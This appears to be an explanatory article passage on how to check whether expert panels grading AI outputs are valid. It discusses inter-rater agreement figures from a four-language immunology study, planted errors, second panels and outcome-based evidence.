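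Panels usually score work that has no answer key, so a whole panel's error is hard to document. In one example, the video on meiosis in the study by Dong and colleagues, all 12 raters accepted a false statement about DNA, and the AI judge that disagreed with them was right.

An AI grader can also agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another, yet have no better judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a medical evaluation in which the intraclass correlation was 0.47 for a group of AI graders and 0.43 for clinicians. They think the AI graders were probably just more consistent.

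Whether AI seems better or worse than experts can depend on what is measured. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, while *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures results. In *TasteVal*, an AI system or a human expert designs experiments for eight machine-learning problems, and a separate AI agent carries them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human attempt in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

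This does not show that the researchers in TASTE were wrong, because choosing between proposals is a different task from designing experiments with quick feedback, and Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5. But a low score for agreement with experts is weak evidence that a system would produce poor research.

### One study, four panels

Agreement on one panel may not carry over to another, even when both use the same guide. In *Language-dependent variation in observed mechanistic performance of web-enabled large language models*, Hu, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked five AI systems 24 questions about immune cells in four languages. A separate panel for each language scored the answers from 0 to 24. Two experts rated each of the 480 answers without knowing which system had written it.

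| Panel | Experts | Krippendorff's alpha | Average gap between two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 0.856 | 2.26 points |
| Traditional Chinese | 6 | 0.735 | 1.88 points |
| Japanese | 2 | 0.487 | 0.62 points |
| Simplified Chinese | 8 | 0.305 | 5.15 points |

The alpha for all the answers together was 0.709, which hides the poor agreement on the Simplified Chinese panel. Differences in how the panels used the scale also raised the alpha. Average scores were about 13 on the Simplified Chinese panel and 22 on the Japanese one. Both ratings of an answer came from the same panel, so a generous panel raised both, and the calculation treats this as a difference between answers.

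The Japanese panel's alpha is instead low because scores varied little between answers. Its two experts gave almost every answer a high score, and the averages for the five systems ranged only from 20.96 to 22.98.

The panels also ranked some systems differently. DeepSeek V4 Flash came third in English and last in the other three languages, while Xiaomi V2.5 Pro Ultra came last in English and third in Traditional Chinese and Japanese. Hu and colleagues can't tell whether the systems or the experts caused these differences, because both the answers and the people scoring them differed between languages. The answers differed partly because the systems searched the web. Having some bilingual experts score answers in two languages would have helped to separate these effects.

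All four panels put Kimi K3 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol in the top two. This is better evidence than high agreement on any single panel, because four groups of experts reached the same conclusion separately. However, they used the same scoring guide, so any fault in it would have affected all four panels.

### Evidence that scores are valid

A panel can look for evidence of validity in four places.

#### Outputs of known quality

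The panel can include some outputs whose quality is known from another source. A program can check the calculations in a dosing plan, and a court may already have ruled on the dispute behind a legal question. If the raters' scores match these results, there is some reason to trust their scores on similar work. Pre-scored outputs, or seeds, serve this purpose only if their scores come from outside the panel. If the panel's own senior experts agreed on the scores, matching them shows that the raters follow those experts.

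Such tests cover only the parts of a task that have a checkable answer, so a clinician who recognises every wrong dose may still misjudge monitoring advice.

#### Planted errors

Planted errors can test whether experts who agree also catch mistakes. Suppose the organisers put a dangerous stopping rule into 20 good dosing plans, and three clinicians all notice it in the same 14 and miss it in the other 6. The clinicians agree on every plan but have missed 30% of the dangerous ones. With only 20 plans, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The set also needs plans without errors, because a rater who failed every plan would catch every planted error.

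In the immunology study, experts could mark an answer as containing a critical error in the biology. In 960 ratings they never did, though they chose "uncertain" 54 times. The answers may have contained no critical errors, or the experts may have missed some. Hu and colleagues warn against concluding that the systems were free of serious faults. A few planted errors would have shown whether the experts could find them.

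Planted errors are usually faults that the organisers have thought of. Raters may find it harder to notice faults that nobody expected.

#### A second panel

A second panel can show whether the scores depend on the people who gave them. It should come from another institution and have no contact with the first. If both panels use the same guide, their agreement shows only that people can apply it consistently. To test the guide too, the second panel has to write its own or judge the outputs without one. If clinicians at another hospital do this and also reject the plans that the first panel rejected, the result probably doesn't come from the wording of the first panel's guide or from local habits. Both panels could still share a belief that is common in their profession.

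#### Later outcomes

The results of using an output are often the best evidence of its quality, because they don't depend on expert opinion. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents' decisions during long tasks. It takes points where an agent could have gone in different directions and uses the recorded outcome to decide which direction was better. It also cites earlier research in which judgments of ideas often reversed after people carried out the ideas.

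Outcomes have drawbacks too, because they can take years to appear and luck affects them. Suppose a wrong dose harms one patient in 50. If a hospital uses ten plans with that dose, each for a different patient, there is an 82% chance that nobody comes to harm, and the plans will look safe. The hospital would need outcomes from many more patients before it could tell good plans from bad ones.

A hospital also sees outcomes only for the plans it uses. If it follows the panel's advice, it may eventually learn that some approved plans were dangerous, but it will never see how the rejected plans would have turned out. To find out whether the panel rejects sound plans, the hospital could ask a second panel to judge a random sample of the rejected ones without knowing the first panel's verdict.
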